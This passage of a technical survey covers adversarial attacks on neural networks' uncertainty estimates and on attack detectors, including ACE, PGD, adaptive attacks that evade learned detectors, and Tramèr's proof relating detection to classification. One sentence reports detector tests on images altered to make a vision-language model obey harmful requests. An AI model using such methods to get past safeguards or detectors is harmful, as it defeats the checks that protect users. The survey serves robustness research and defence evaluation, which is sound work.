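With a budget of 0.005, just over one grey level out of 255, the ranking of predictions by confidence was close to the worst possible. Almost all of EfficientNet's most confident 20% of predictions were wrong. The smaller budget is about an eighth of a grey level. Ordinary image files can't store a change that small, so the attack is a threat only where an attacker can feed unrounded pixel values to the network.

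The ensemble resisted the smaller budget better than a single network but failed under the larger one. Dropout offered no protection in this test, and the attack worked without taking it into account. For MobileNetV2 with a budget of 0.005, lowering or raising the softmax confidence of a single run with dropout off gave an AURC of 0.623, while attacking the predictive entropy of the 30 dropout runs gave 0.588. Ranking predictions by the variance between runs didn't help either.

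Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked SelectiveNet, a network with a separate output trained to decide which inputs to reject. On CIFAR-10, one version accepted 64.8% of the test images and got 0.12% of those wrong. After the attack, it accepted the same share but got 7.96% of them wrong. Its error rate over all test images was 5.17%, so nearly all its mistakes were now among the accepted predictions.

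An attacker can damage a network's uncertainty estimates without access to the network's internals. Galil and El-Yaniv computed the gradients on ten ResNet50 networks of their own and used only the predicted labels from the network under attack. EfficientNet's AURC rose to 0.185 with a budget of 0.005. A budget of 0.05 raised it to 0.301, which is worse than ranking the predictions at random.

An attacker using ACE must know which predictions are correct, which makes the attack hard to use on a large scale. The attacker could use a more accurate model's predictions in place of the true labels, and some attackers may not need the labels at all. Galil and El-Yaniv describe a lender that grants loans only when its model is confident that the applicant will repay. An attacker who wants to bankrupt the lender could raise the confidence of every approval and lower that of every refusal, and a check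 on the model's accuracy would not reveal the attack.

### Networks that predict their own uncertainty

Ensembles and dropout need several predictions for each input. Dirichlet-based models get both kinds of uncertainty from one. Instead of a single set of class probabilities, the network outputs a positive number $\alpha_k$ for each class, which works like a count of examples seen. The predicted probability and the total evidence are

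$$\bar p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}, \qquad \alpha_0 = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k$$

With two classes, counts of (100, 100) and (1, 1) both give a 50/50 prediction. The first suggests an ambiguous image of a familiar kind, and the second suggests an image unlike anything in the training data.

Kopetzki and colleagues tested four such models, which differ mainly in their training. PriorNet learns from examples of OOD inputs, PostNet estimates the density of the training data, DDNet imitates an ensemble, and EvNet learns from the familiar data alone with a squared-error loss. The models had to tell CIFAR-10 images from SVHN house numbers by their differential entropy, which is low when the evidence strongly favors one set of probabilities. The researchers used PGD either to raise this entropy on the familiar images or to lower it on the unfamiliar ones. The table gives the area under the precision-recall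 curve, in percent, for an $L_2$ budget of 0.5.

| Model | No attack | Familiar images attacked | Unfamiliar images attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 81.8 | 22.4 | 23.3 |
| PriorNet | 54.4 | 17.9 | 19.5 |
| DDNet | 82.8 | 28.9 | 20.8 |
| EvNet | 80.3 | 21.7 | 34.6 |

Unlike the AUROC, this measure depends on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The figures are consistent with a test on the standard test sets, with familiar images as the positives. In that case, guessing would score about 28 and a completely reversed ranking would score 15.4, which is exactly what several models scored under larger attacks. So most of the scores were below guessing even with a budget of 0.5, which is about 2 out of 255 per pixel value if spread evenly.

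Attacks aimed only at the label had already misled these models. When Kopetzki and colleagues used PGD to change the predicted class on CIFAR-10, larger perturbations generally made the models rate the attacked images as more familiar than the clean ones. The separate estimate of evidence was as easy to manipulate as the class probabilities.

### Making unfamiliar images look certain

Because no label is correct for an OOD input, an attacker can raise the network's confidence in the class it already predicts. Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022), in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, take the class with the highest probability, move the image a small step towards it, and repeat this ten times. They chose this class because it is usually closer to the image than any other class.

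The tests covered ensembles and three methods that estimate uncertainty with a single network. DUQ measures how far an input's features are from the centre of each class. DUE and SNGP put a Gaussian process, a model meant to become less certain away from its training data, on top of the learned features. Each system rejected any prediction with less than 90% confidence. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images rejected before and after the attack. For networks trained on MNIST, the unfamiliar images came from notMNIST, a set of images of letters, and the attack budget was 0.1. For those trained on CIFAR-10, the images came from SVHN and the budget was 0.016, or 4/255.

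| Method | notMNIST, before | notMNIST, after | SVHN, before | SVHN, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 44% | 26% | 53% | 43% |
| Ensemble, adversarially trained | 60% | 44% | 93% | 65% |
| DUQ | 98% | 78% | 100% | 72% |
| DUE | 69% | 1% | 95% | 81% |
| SNGP | 80% | 17% | 90% | 2% |

No method was dependable on both datasets. DUE failed on the letters but worked fairly well on the house numbers. DUQ did better than most at first, but with a budget of 16 out of 255 it rejected only 4% of the house numbers.

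The ensembles are probably less robust than they look, because Zeng and colleagues attacked them with one step instead of ten. With the largest budget, the ordinary ensemble rejected 76% of the SVHN images, more than without any attack. A larger budget can't weaken a well-designed attack, because the attacker can use less than all of it, so the single step probably overshot.

### The dispute over Bayesian neural networks

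Most of these methods only approximate Bayesian inference or replace it with something else. A more faithful Bayesian network might be harder to attack, and *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone et al., 2020) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It proves that, in the limit of infinite data, the gradient of the loss averages to zero over all plausible networks, so an attack that uses this average gradient has no direction to follow.

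The toy example of cats at (1, 0) and dogs at (−1, 0) shows how the gradients cancel. The training data never vary in the second coordinate, so they don't constrain its weight. Suppose two networks are equally plausible, with margins $x + 10y$ and $x - 10y$. Changing $y$ easily fools either network, but in opposite directions, so the average gradient along $y$ is zero at the cat. With unlimited data, the networks fit perfectly along the manifold, so the loss gradient vanishes in that direction too.

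However, the average confidence can still change near a starting point where the gradient is zero. At the cat, both networks are 73% confident. If an attacker moves $y$ by 0.2 in either direction, one margin becomes 3 and the other −1, and the average confidence falls to 61%. A move of 0.5 lowers it to 51%. The averaged label never flips, so the Bayesian average protects the label in this example, but an attacker can easily make the correct prediction uncertain. FGSM would miss this direction, while PGD would find it by starting from a random point.

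Carbone and colleagues also reported that two popular gradient attacks failed against Bayesian networks, and that the more accurate of these networks were also more robust. Bortolussi and colleagues (2022) argued the same in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*.

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, accept the theory for unlimited data but reject the experimental evidence. They found errors in the published code behind several claims of robustness, and saw no sign of special robustness after correcting the errors. The claims they dispute include Smith and Gal's finding that dropout uncertainty helps modestly in detecting attacked photographs of cats and dogs.

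They also warn that some researchers attack randomized networks the wrong way. An attacker should follow the gradient of the loss of the average prediction, because the system uses that prediction. Averaging the gradients of the separate networks' losses instead usually gives a weaker attack, which makes the defence look better.

Feng and colleagues then trained their own Bayesian networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR-10, using HMC, the reference method, and three faster approximations. Simple PGD attacks defeated all of them on three tasks. The networks misclassified attacked images, and their uncertainty estimates didn't reveal the attacks, even when the attacker targeted only the label. When the networks had to reject unfamiliar images, attacks made them mostly reject familiar ones.

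The HMC result matters most because a crude approximation can't explain it. Gal and Smith's HMC network had resisted an attack fairly well, but it was tested on artificial digits that came much closer to the assumptions of their proof than ordinary datasets do. On ordinary datasets, the evidence favours Feng and colleagues. Real training sets are finite, so the cancellation that Carbone and colleagues proved need not happen.

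### Steering the whole predictive distribution

A Bayesian model outputs a distribution over possible answers, and an attacker can try to choose that distribution. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, have the attacker write down a target distribution $\pi_A$ and solve

$$\min_{x'} \; \text{KL}\bigl(\pi_A(y) \,\|\, p(y \mid x', D)\bigr)$$

where $p(y \mid x', D)$ is the model's prediction after training on data $D$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ. A target with equal probabilities for every class makes a classifier unsure, and a target that puts everything on one class makes it certain.

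The attacker only needs to be able to sample networks from the model. However, the gradient contains one average over the sampled networks divided by another, and with a small sample this ratio is biased even if each average is unbiased. Arce and colleagues remove this bias by combining estimates from samples of different sizes.

The target was a small Bayesian network trained on MNIST, with notMNIST as the unfamiliar data. An $L_2$ budget of 0.5, or about 0.018 per pixel if spread evenly, was enough to raise the entropy of the network's predictions on digits so far that entropy could barely distinguish digits from letters. Lowering the entropy on letters was harder, but the same budget still removed most of the difference. It was probably harder because the input has to move deep into one class, whereas raising entropy only requires moving it towards the nearest decision boundary.

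The method also works on regression. For a network that predicts a wine's quality from 11 chemical measurements, the researchers set a target with twice the mean and four times the variance of the original prediction. The attack raised the predicted probability that one wine would score above 7.5 from almost zero to more than 90%. In related tests on the wine data, attackers who didn't know the network's architecture did almost as well as those who had the network.

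Uncertainty was harder to manipulate in a simple linear model with an exact Bayesian solution. With many training points, the model's variance came mostly from noise in the data, which an attacker couldn't affect by changing the input. With only ten, an attacker could raise the variance, but mostly by moving the input away from the data, where a good uncertainty estimate should rise anyway.

### Does adversarial training protect confidence?

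Adversarial training usually protects the predicted label, but it doesn't necessarily protect the confidence. A network can keep the correct label under every perturbation within the attack budget while its confidence in that label ranges from barely above that of the next most likely class to 100%.

Galil and El-Yaniv repeated their attack on an EfficientNet trained partly on adversarial examples. With a budget of 0.0005, its AURC rose to 0.145, compared with 0.292 for the ordinary version. With a budget of 0.005, it rose to 0.570, slightly worse than the ordinary version's 0.553. They suggest that adversarial training focuses on changes large enough to cross a boundary and neglects the small ones that ACE uses. The adversarially trained ensembles of Zeng and colleagues did better, rejecting more attacked images than ordinary ensembles. But they also rejected more images before any attack,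 and they still accepted 35% of the attacked house numbers when the training and attack budgets were both 4/255.

Training on attacks against the uncertainty estimate can also make the estimate stable but useless. Kopetzki and colleagues trained Dirichlet-based models on images that PGD had altered to change their differential entropy. They then checked, for noisy copies of each image, whether they could prove that the model's decision between "familiar" and "unfamiliar" was correct and stable. With DDNet at a medium noise level, they could do this for every unfamiliar image (from SVHN) but for only 4.4% of the familiar ones (from CIFAR-10). The model was calling nearly everything unfamiliar, an answer that no perturbation can change but that doesn't help sort inputs.

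The most direct tests come from Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*. They trained Bayesian networks on MNIST in several ways and attacked them with an $L_2$ budget of 2. One attack was designed only to raise the predictive entropy. Another, PGD+, which Feng and colleagues devised, used 25 steps to attack the label and 25 to attack the entropy. The table gives the negative log-likelihood (lower is better), with accuracy in brackets. The negative log-likelihood penalises both confident mistakes and unnecessary uncertainty.

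| Training | Clean | PGD | PGD+ | Entropy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.12 (96%) | 16.33 (6%) | 3.02 (53%) | 0.41 (89%) |
| One-step adversarial | 2.82 (87%) | 14.90 (14%) | 5.54 (60%) | 3.24 (79%) |
| Mixture of random attacks | 0.22 (97%) | 2.88 (70%) | 0.91 (87%) | 0.43 (94%) |

Training on a mixture of attacks of different kinds and strengths, including PGD+, protected both the label and the probabilities against PGD and PGD+. Under the pure entropy attack, this training raised accuracy from 89% to 94%, but neither it nor any other defence in the comparison improved the likelihood.

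One-step adversarial training gave worse probabilities than ordinary training under both attacks that involved entropy. But this is weak evidence about the stronger PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, because the one-step network was already poor on clean images. If nearly all of its clean score of 2.82 came from the 13% of images it got wrong, its average score on those images was above 20, which corresponds to a probability of less than one in a hundred million for the correct digit.

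The benefit was much clearer in regression. On the wine data, an entropy attack raised the negative log-likelihood of an ordinary Bayesian network from 1.16 to 185, and that of a one-step adversarially trained network from 1.15 to 20. Training on a mixture of attacks kept the figure under attack at 1.69. Training on half clean and half attacked inputs, with a second network that learned to generate all the attacks, kept it at 1.34, so a defender didn't need to specify the attacks in advance to protect the predicted distribution.

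## Do detectors built on one attack catch another?

A defender who doesn't trust a network's uncertainty estimates can train a separate detector on examples of attacks, but the detector may be used against attacks it wasn't trained on. Several older detectors did much worse on such attacks, and one did far worse than guessing. Newer detectors transfer better, but many of the attacks in their tests closely resemble the training attack. The two newer detectors tested against attackers trying to evade them did noticeably worse.

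### How to train a detector

Most learned detectors follow the same recipe:

1. Attack a set of clean images, for example with FGSM.
2. Turn every image, clean or attacked, into a list of numbers. These can be the pixels, the activations in the classifier's inner layers, or a few scores such as the classifier's confidence.
3. Fit a second classifier that predicts from these numbers whether someone has attacked the image.

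The second classifier is often a logistic regression. From the scores $s_1, \dots, s_m$ it computes

$$P(\text{attacked}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\bigl(-b - \sum_{i} w_i s_i\bigr)}$$

and training chooses the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$. If a weight is positive, a higher score makes an image more suspicious. If it is negative, a higher score makes the image less suspicious.

A detector can learn any difference between the clean and attacked images in its training data, including differences specific to how the attack was run. FGSM changes almost every pixel value by exactly the perturbation budget, which leaves a speckle of constant strength. BIM and PGD tend to produce images that the network classifies with high confidence, while the Carlini-Wagner attack with $\kappa = 0$ produces low-confidence images with much smaller changes. On CIFAR-10, an FGSM example with a budget of 8/255 is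 about 1.7 from the original image in $L_2$ distance, while the examples Carlini and Wagner made for an undefended network were 0.17 away on average. A detector that relies on FGSM's speckle may miss them.

### Hard to detect, or just unfamiliar?

Metzen and colleagues proposed a detector, a small neural network that takes the activations in the classifier's inner layers as input. When Carlini and Wagner rebuilt it for CIFAR-10, it caught 99% of the examples from two simple attacks, FGSM and JSMA (which changes only a few pixels by a large amount). Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and also flagged 28% of clean images.

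Carlini and Wagner don't specify which attack they used to train that version, but they trained similar detectors on examples from their own attack, so this may not be a failure of transfer. Examples from their attack can be hard to detect even for a detector trained on them. A detector by Li and colleagues, which checks for unusual statistics in the inner layers, had detected 80% of the examples from an older attack on ImageNet with no false positives. When Carlini and Wagner trained it on CIFAR-10 examples from their own attack, its first stage detected 56% of them and wrongly flagged 40% of clean images.

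To tell the two explanations apart, one has to test the same attack on two detectors, one trained on that attack and one trained on another. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, did this with four attacks, three image datasets and two network designs. They fitted logistic regressions to three sets of scores:

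- **Density and confidence.** This combines the feature-density score of Feinman and colleagues with the network's confidence.
- **Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID).** This estimates how many dimensions the data seem to have around an image.
- **Mahalanobis distance.** This measures how far an image's features are from those of the nearest class, allowing for how much the features normally vary.

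LID, which Ma and colleagues introduced as a way to detect attacks, relies on how quickly neighbours accumulate with distance. If points are spread evenly along a line, doubling the search radius doubles the number of neighbours. On a plane it quadruples the number, and in $m$ dimensions it multiplies it by $2^m$. If $r_1 \le \dots \le r_k$ are the distances from an image's features to those of its $k$ nearest neighbours, the estimate is

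$$\text{LID}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is higher when an image's nearest neighbours are at similar distances from it. Three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give a LID of 1.4, while neighbours at 3, 3.5 and 4 give 7.1. If an attack pushes an image away from the surface on which natural images lie, its nearest neighbours are all about equally far away, so its LID should be high. The detector computes LID at several layers and learns a weight for each.

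The table gives the AUROCs for a DenseNet (a type of convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10. Each column is the attack used in testing.

| Scores | Detector trained on | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density and confidence | Same attack | 0.860 | 0.968 | 0.681 | 0.587 |
| Density and confidence | FGSM | 0.860 | 0.031 | 0.683 | 0.532 |
| LID | Same attack | 0.982 | 0.997 | 0.851 | 0.801 |
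| LID | FGSM | 0.982 | 0.946 | 0.709 | 0.715 |
| Mahalanobis | Same attack | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.834 | 0.873 |
| Mahalanobis | FGSM | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.834 | 0.880 |

The Mahalanobis detector trained on FGSM scored 0.999 on FGSM and 0.834 on DeepFool. Training it on DeepFool gave the same 0.834, so the drop came entirely from DeepFool being harder to detect rather than from poor transfer. LID trained on FGSM dropped from 0.982 to 0.709, and training it on DeepFool would have recovered about half of that drop.

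The Mahalanobis detector didn't always transfer this well. Training it on FGSM instead of DeepFool lowered its AUROC on DeepFool from 0.916 to 0.781 for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, and from 0.957 to 0.722 for one trained on SVHN. Averaged over the three unfamiliar attacks and all six combinations of network and dataset, training on FGSM lowered AUROC by 0.03 for the Mahalanobis detector, 0.11 for LID, and 0.15 for density and confidence.

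### How a detector can do worse than guessing

The density-and-confidence detector scored 0.031 on BIM, meaning it rated the attacked image as less suspicious than the clean one in 97% of pairs. A single score can produce this reversal on its own.

Suppose a detector's only input is the classifier's confidence. Three clean images have confidences of 0.85, 0.92 and 0.995, and two FGSM images have 0.55 and 0.70. Training gives confidence a negative weight, so lower confidence produces a higher suspicion score. Both FGSM images score higher than every clean image, so the AUROC is 1.

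If we then test the detector on two BIM images with confidences of 0.99 and 0.999, its AUROC is 1/6, or 0.17, because the BIM image has the lower confidence in only one of the six pairs of a BIM image and a clean image (0.99 against 0.995). A detector trained on BIM would have learned a positive weight and scored 5/6, or 0.83.

The results of Lee and colleagues fit this pattern closely. On the DenseNet, the detector trained on BIM had an AUROC of 0.968. Completely reversing its ranking would give 0.032, almost exactly what the FGSM-trained detector scored. On the ResNet, the BIM-trained detector scored 0.823 and the FGSM-trained one 0.162. Confidence is the likelier cause of the reversal, because BIM often raises it well above its value on clean images. The density score might have contributed too, since whether it rises or falls also depends on the attack. It fell for almost all images under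 the long BIM attack of Feinman and colleagues, but rose for most under the Carlini-Wagner attack.

A logistic regression can't flag both unusually low and unusually high confidence, because it gives confidence a single weight, which is either positive or negative. A distance grows whichever way the features move, which may be one reason the Mahalanobis detector transferred better.

### Newer detectors

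Four papers from 2025 and 2026 report much better transfer.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, build a detector on CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions. They reason that a model trained on hundreds of millions of image-text pairs already represents natural images well. They add a small trainable network to CLIP's image encoder and represent the wording of the descriptions "clean" and "adversarial" as vectors that are also learned. They tested the detector on photographs of faces.

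*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) computes 51 hand-designed measurements of each image, such as how much of its detail is at high frequencies and how sharply its brightness changes. A small classifier then uses these measurements to decide whether the image is adversarial, without using the attacked classifier.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, also use CLIP-style models. They measure how similar each image is to 70 general descriptions of animals, vehicles, food and other categories, and summarise the similarities in 43 numbers. Some of these numbers measure how much the similarities change when they slightly shift or blur the image. In one test, adding these stability measures improved detection more than adding any other group of features.

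*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses a secret bit. It multiplies each pixel value by a power of ten, drops the decimals, and rounds the result down or up to a prime number, depending on the bit. With a multiplier of 100, a value of 0.38 becomes 38 and then either 37 or 41. The detector then finds the image's neighbours both among the rounded images and among the classifier's features, and measures how differently the two groups are arranged.

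The table gives each detector's results on attacks that were not in its training data. AutoAttack is the standard combination of strong attacks, and MI-FGSM is another name for the momentum iterative method (MIM).

| Detector | Training attack | Unseen attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | One of eight gradient attacks | The other seven | 94.5–99.9% accuracy |
| Yang and colleagues | FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner or DAmageNet | The other three | 86.2–99.6% accuracy |
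| Vashagh and Razavi-Far | PGD | Carlini-Wagner, MI-FGSM, AutoAttack, flow | AUROC 0.901–0.998 |
| Kaul and colleagues | FGSM and PGD | Carlini-Wagner, Square, spatial, patch | 93.5–97.5% accuracy |

### How different were the unseen attacks?

All eight attacks in the face experiment follow the gradient of a loss, and most are variants of FGSM or BIM. PGD, for instance, differs from BIM in little more than its starting point. The detector of Zhang and colleagues had most trouble with TIPIM, an attack designed to hide people's identity from face recognition. After training on FGSM, its accuracy on TIPIM was still 94.5%, but this overstates how well it did. Judging from the published scores, one class, presumably the clean images, made up only about 7% of the test set, so always answering "adversarial" would have been about 93% accurate. That constant answer would have a macro-F1 score, which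 weights both classes equally, of about 48%. The detector's macro-F1 fell from 99.8% on FGSM to 84.4% on TIPIM, a clear drop but still well above that baseline. With a different perturbation budget, it scored 98.8% on TIPIM.

Yang and colleagues used a more varied set. It included the Carlini-Wagner attack, which works quite differently from FGSM and PGD, and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of altered ImageNet images that fool many networks. When the attack changes, a detector may rank images less accurately or its threshold may no longer be suitable, and their results separate these two problems. One of their detectors, trained on PGD, had an AUROC of 0.998 on Carlini-Wagner examples but an accuracy of only 91.6%. With an AUROC that high, some threshold must classify at least 96% of a balanced test set correctly. The detector still ranked the images almost perfectly, but the threshold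 it had learned from PGD was wrong for Carlini-Wagner. A defender can avoid part of this problem by choosing the threshold from clean images alone, which fixes the false positive rate whatever the attack.

Yang and colleagues also tested images altered to make a vision-language model obey harmful requests. The detector's accuracy rose from 86.8% when changes were limited to 16/255 to 98.2% when they were unlimited. However, they split these images into training and test sets, so it isn't clear that the attack was new to the detector.

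In tests by Vashagh and Razavi-Far, training on PGD transferred well to other attacks, but less well to those that least resembled PGD. MI-FGSM had the same budget, step size and number of steps as the PGD attack used in training, and differed mainly in adding momentum. AutoAttack also had the same budget, and two of its four standard components are improved versions of PGD. The Carlini-Wagner attack has a different objective, and the flow attack moves pixels around instead of changing their colours. Training on PGD instead of the attack used in testing lowered the average AUROC by about 0.02 for MI-FGSM and AutoAttack, and by about 0.05 for the Carlini-Wagner and flow attacks.

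Some of these tests were also easy. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the confidence of one CLIP model alone detected all five attacks with an AUROC of at least 0.994, so a detector can transfer well there without having learned anything general about attacks. On CIFAR-10, the same model's confidence reached only 0.704 on Carlini-Wagner examples, while the PGD-trained detector reached 0.904.

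Kaul and colleagues held out the widest range of attacks. Square tries random changes without using gradients, the spatial attack rotates and shifts the image, and the patch attack covers part of it with a conspicuous pattern. The lowest accuracy, on Square, was 93.5%. But feature squeezing, a much simpler method that compares the classifier's predictions before and after slight smoothing, did nearly as well in the same test, with accuracies between 89.5% and 94.5%. The prime-number detector also seems sensitive to its settings. Using ten neighbours instead of eight lowered its accuracy in another test from 97.9% to 86.2%.

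### An unseen attack is not an adaptive one

A held-out attack takes no account of the detector, so good transfer doesn't imply resistance to adaptive attacks.

Against learned detectors, Carlini and Wagner used the same extra-class method that mostly failed against the dropout detector. Suppose the classifier has $N$ classes with logits $Z_F(x)_i$, and the detector has a logit $Z_D(x)$ that is positive when it flags the image. With "adversarial" as class $N+1$, the combined logits are

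$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z_F(x)_i & \text{if } i \le N \\ \bigl(Z_D(x) + 1\bigr) \cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j & \text{if } i = N+1 \end{cases}$$

When the largest class logit is 10, a detector logit of 0.2 gives the extra class a logit of 12, so $G$ picks the extra class, while a detector logit of −0.2 gives it 8, so $G$ picks an ordinary class. An image that $G$ assigns to an ordinary wrong class has fooled both the classifier and the detector, and the attacker can find one by running the usual attack on $G$.

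An adaptive attack, designed to evade the detector as well as fool the classifier, completely defeated Metzen and colleagues' detector. The average distortion on CIFAR-10 rose by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, but the changes were still invisible. Two other detectors had caught about 98% of Carlini-Wagner examples on MNIST when the attacker ignored them. Gong and colleagues trained a separate network to classify images as clean or adversarial, while Grosse and colleagues added an "adversarial" class to the classifier itself. Adaptive attacks succeeded every time against both, with only about 10% more distortion than was needed to fool an undefended network. An attacker who had to train a substitute for Grosse and colleagues' defended network still succeeded 98% of the time.

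Of the four newer papers, the one by Vashagh and Razavi-Far and the one by Kaul and colleagues report tests against adaptive attacks. Those by Zhang and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues report tests against only known and unseen attacks. There are theoretical reasons to expect adaptive attacks to be much harder to resist.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector had an average AUROC of 0.793 on CIFAR-10 and 0.838 on STL-10, a similar dataset with larger images, when the attack took the detector into account. With the same model on CIFAR-10, it had scored at least 0.986 on each attack it was trained on. It still did better than four detectors based on distances and densities in CLIP's feature space, including LID and Mahalanobis distance, which averaged between 0.656 and 0.693 on CIFAR-10. The paper describes the attack only as "detector-aware optimization", so its strength is hard to judge.

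Kaul and colleagues gave the attacker everything except the secret bits. The attacker averaged over many guesses at the bits, but the detector still caught between 84% and 90% of the attacks on three datasets. On CIFAR-10, detection fell from 86.7% with none of the bits revealed to 76.2% with half revealed and 55.2% with all revealed, which they describe as near chance. The defence therefore depends on keeping the bits secret.

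Even the results with a secret key may overstate the detector's robustness. The attack penalised any change in the classifier's features as well as in the rounded image, but changing the label requires changing those features. An attack on the detector's own output would avoid this conflict and might succeed more often.

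## Is detecting adversarial examples easier than classifying them?

A proof from 2022 suggests that detecting adversarial examples is not as much easier than classifying them as researchers had hoped. If we ignore computing time, a defender who can refuse to label an image can withstand perturbations about twice as large as one who must label every image, at the same accuracy. Researchers turned to detection largely because most attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly had failed. Detection looked easier because a detector only has to notice that something is wrong with an attacked photograph of a cat, whereas a robust classifier still has to recognise the cat.

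### The verdict on ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on detecting adversarial examples. Six were much less effective than their inventors believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about them. All ten failed against a fully informed attacker. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. The weakest used a second neural network to spot attacks, and an attacker who can fool the first network can usually fool the second as well. Carlini and Wagner concluded that no known intrinsic property separates adversarial examples from natural images.

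They also gave five pieces of advice on testing a detector:

- Use strong iterative attacks. FGSM is a reasonable first test, but most detectors that catch it fail against stronger attacks.
- Show that even a fully informed attacker fails.
- Report the detection rate together with the false positive rate, preferably at a false positive rate of 1%. On a balanced test set, an accuracy of 60% could mean that the detector catches 20% of attacks with no false alarms, or that it catches 80% and flags 60% of clean images.
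- Test on more than MNIST, because detectors that worked there often failed on CIFAR-10.
- Publish the code. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors themselves.

### From a detector to a classifier

A detector that passes even a careful test may be robust, or it may just be hard to attack with known methods. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) offers a check that needs no new attack.

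Treat the classifier and its detector as one function $f$ that outputs either a class or the symbol $\bot$, for "rejected". This system is robust on an image $x$ with label $y$, at distance $\varepsilon$, if

$$f(x) = y \quad\text{and}\quad f(\hat x) \in \{y, \bot\} \;\text{ whenever }\; d(x, \hat x) \le \varepsilon$$

The first condition rules out a system that rejects everything. The share of images that meet both conditions is the robust accuracy with detection.

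Tramèr proved that any such system yields an ordinary classifier, with no option to reject, that has at least the same robust accuracy at distance $\varepsilon/2$. The classifier handles an input $\hat x$ as follows:

1. Run the detector system. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat x$, search every input within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that it accepts, and output the label of that input.
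3. If there is no such input, guess.

This works because a system that is robust on a clean image $x$ either correctly labels or rejects every point inside the circle of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x$. The attacker moves the image by at most $\varepsilon/2$, to a point $\hat x$. The circle of radius $\varepsilon/2$ around $\hat x$ lies entirely inside the larger one, so every accepted point in it has the right label. It also contains $x$, which the system accepts, so the search always finds an accepted point.

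The proof runs through the ways in which the new classifier could get $\hat x$ wrong, and shows that each contradicts the system's robustness on $x$:

- The system accepted $\hat x$ and gave it a wrong label. But $\hat x$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, where the system never does this.
- The system rejected $\hat x$, and the search found an accepted input $x'$ with a wrong label. By the triangle inequality, $d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat x) + d(\hat x, x') \le \varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon$, so $x'$ is also too close to $x$ for this to happen.
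- The search found nothing, and the guess was wrong. Then the system must have rejected $x$ as well, although robustness requires it to label $x$ correctly.

The new classifier also loses no accuracy on clean images, because it copies the system's label whenever there is one.

Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender repeats each bit three times, so that the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because two flips never turn one valid message into the other, but can correct only one. If 000 becomes 010, the nearest valid message is still 000, but if it becomes 110, the nearest is 111, which is wrong. Clean images correspond to valid messages, and the search corresponds to looking for the nearest one.

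### From a classifier to a detector

The construction also works in reverse. Given a classifier that is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$, one can build a detector system for distance $\varepsilon$ that rejects $\hat x$ if any input within $\varepsilon/2$ of it gets a different label from $\hat x$. Suppose this system accepts an attacked image with a wrong label. Then the classifier gives the same wrong label to everything within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$, including the point midway between $\hat x$ and $x$. That point is also within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$, so the classifier wasn't robust on $x$ after all. (This step needs a distance for which midpoints exist, as they do for $L_2$ and $L_\infty$.)

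This direction lowers clean accuracy. The system accepts a clean image only if the classifier's label is constant everywhere around it, so its clean accuracy equals the classifier's robust accuracy. For example, if a classifier correctly labels 94% of images when clean and 75% under attack, the system correctly labels only 75% of clean images. It rejects the other 19% that the classifier labelled correctly, and possibly some that it mislabelled.

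### Two claims of 90%

Tramèr illustrates the theorem with two imaginary papers on CIFAR-10. One claims a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255. The other claims 90% at 8/255 for a system that may reject inputs. Readers would immediately be suspicious of the first claim, because the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at 4/255 at the time. By the theorem, the second claim implies the first, so it deserves the same suspicion, even though it sounds more modest because detection is supposedly easy.

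The 79% figure is now out of date, but the current one has to be estimated because the standard leaderboard ranks CIFAR-10 classifiers at 8/255, not 4/255. A 2021 version of that leaderboard, in *RobustBench* (2020), lists about 64% for the best classifiers trained without extra data and 66.6% for the best overall. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a top score of 75.28%, for a model with 93.6% accuracy on clean images. That model's accuracy at 4/255 must lie between these two numbers. In the 2021 classifiers trained without extra data, halving the budget from 8/255 to 4/255 recovered about 60% of the accuracy lost to the attack. The same proportion would put the newer model at roughly 86%, so a claim of 90% would still be a record.

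*MeanSparse* (2024) reached the 75.28% by suppressing small variations in the features of an adversarially trained network that had scored 73.71%. This partly hides the gradients that attacks follow, which can make a network look more robust than it is. However, the gain also appeared under attacks that use no gradients, and an adaptive attack removed only a little of it.

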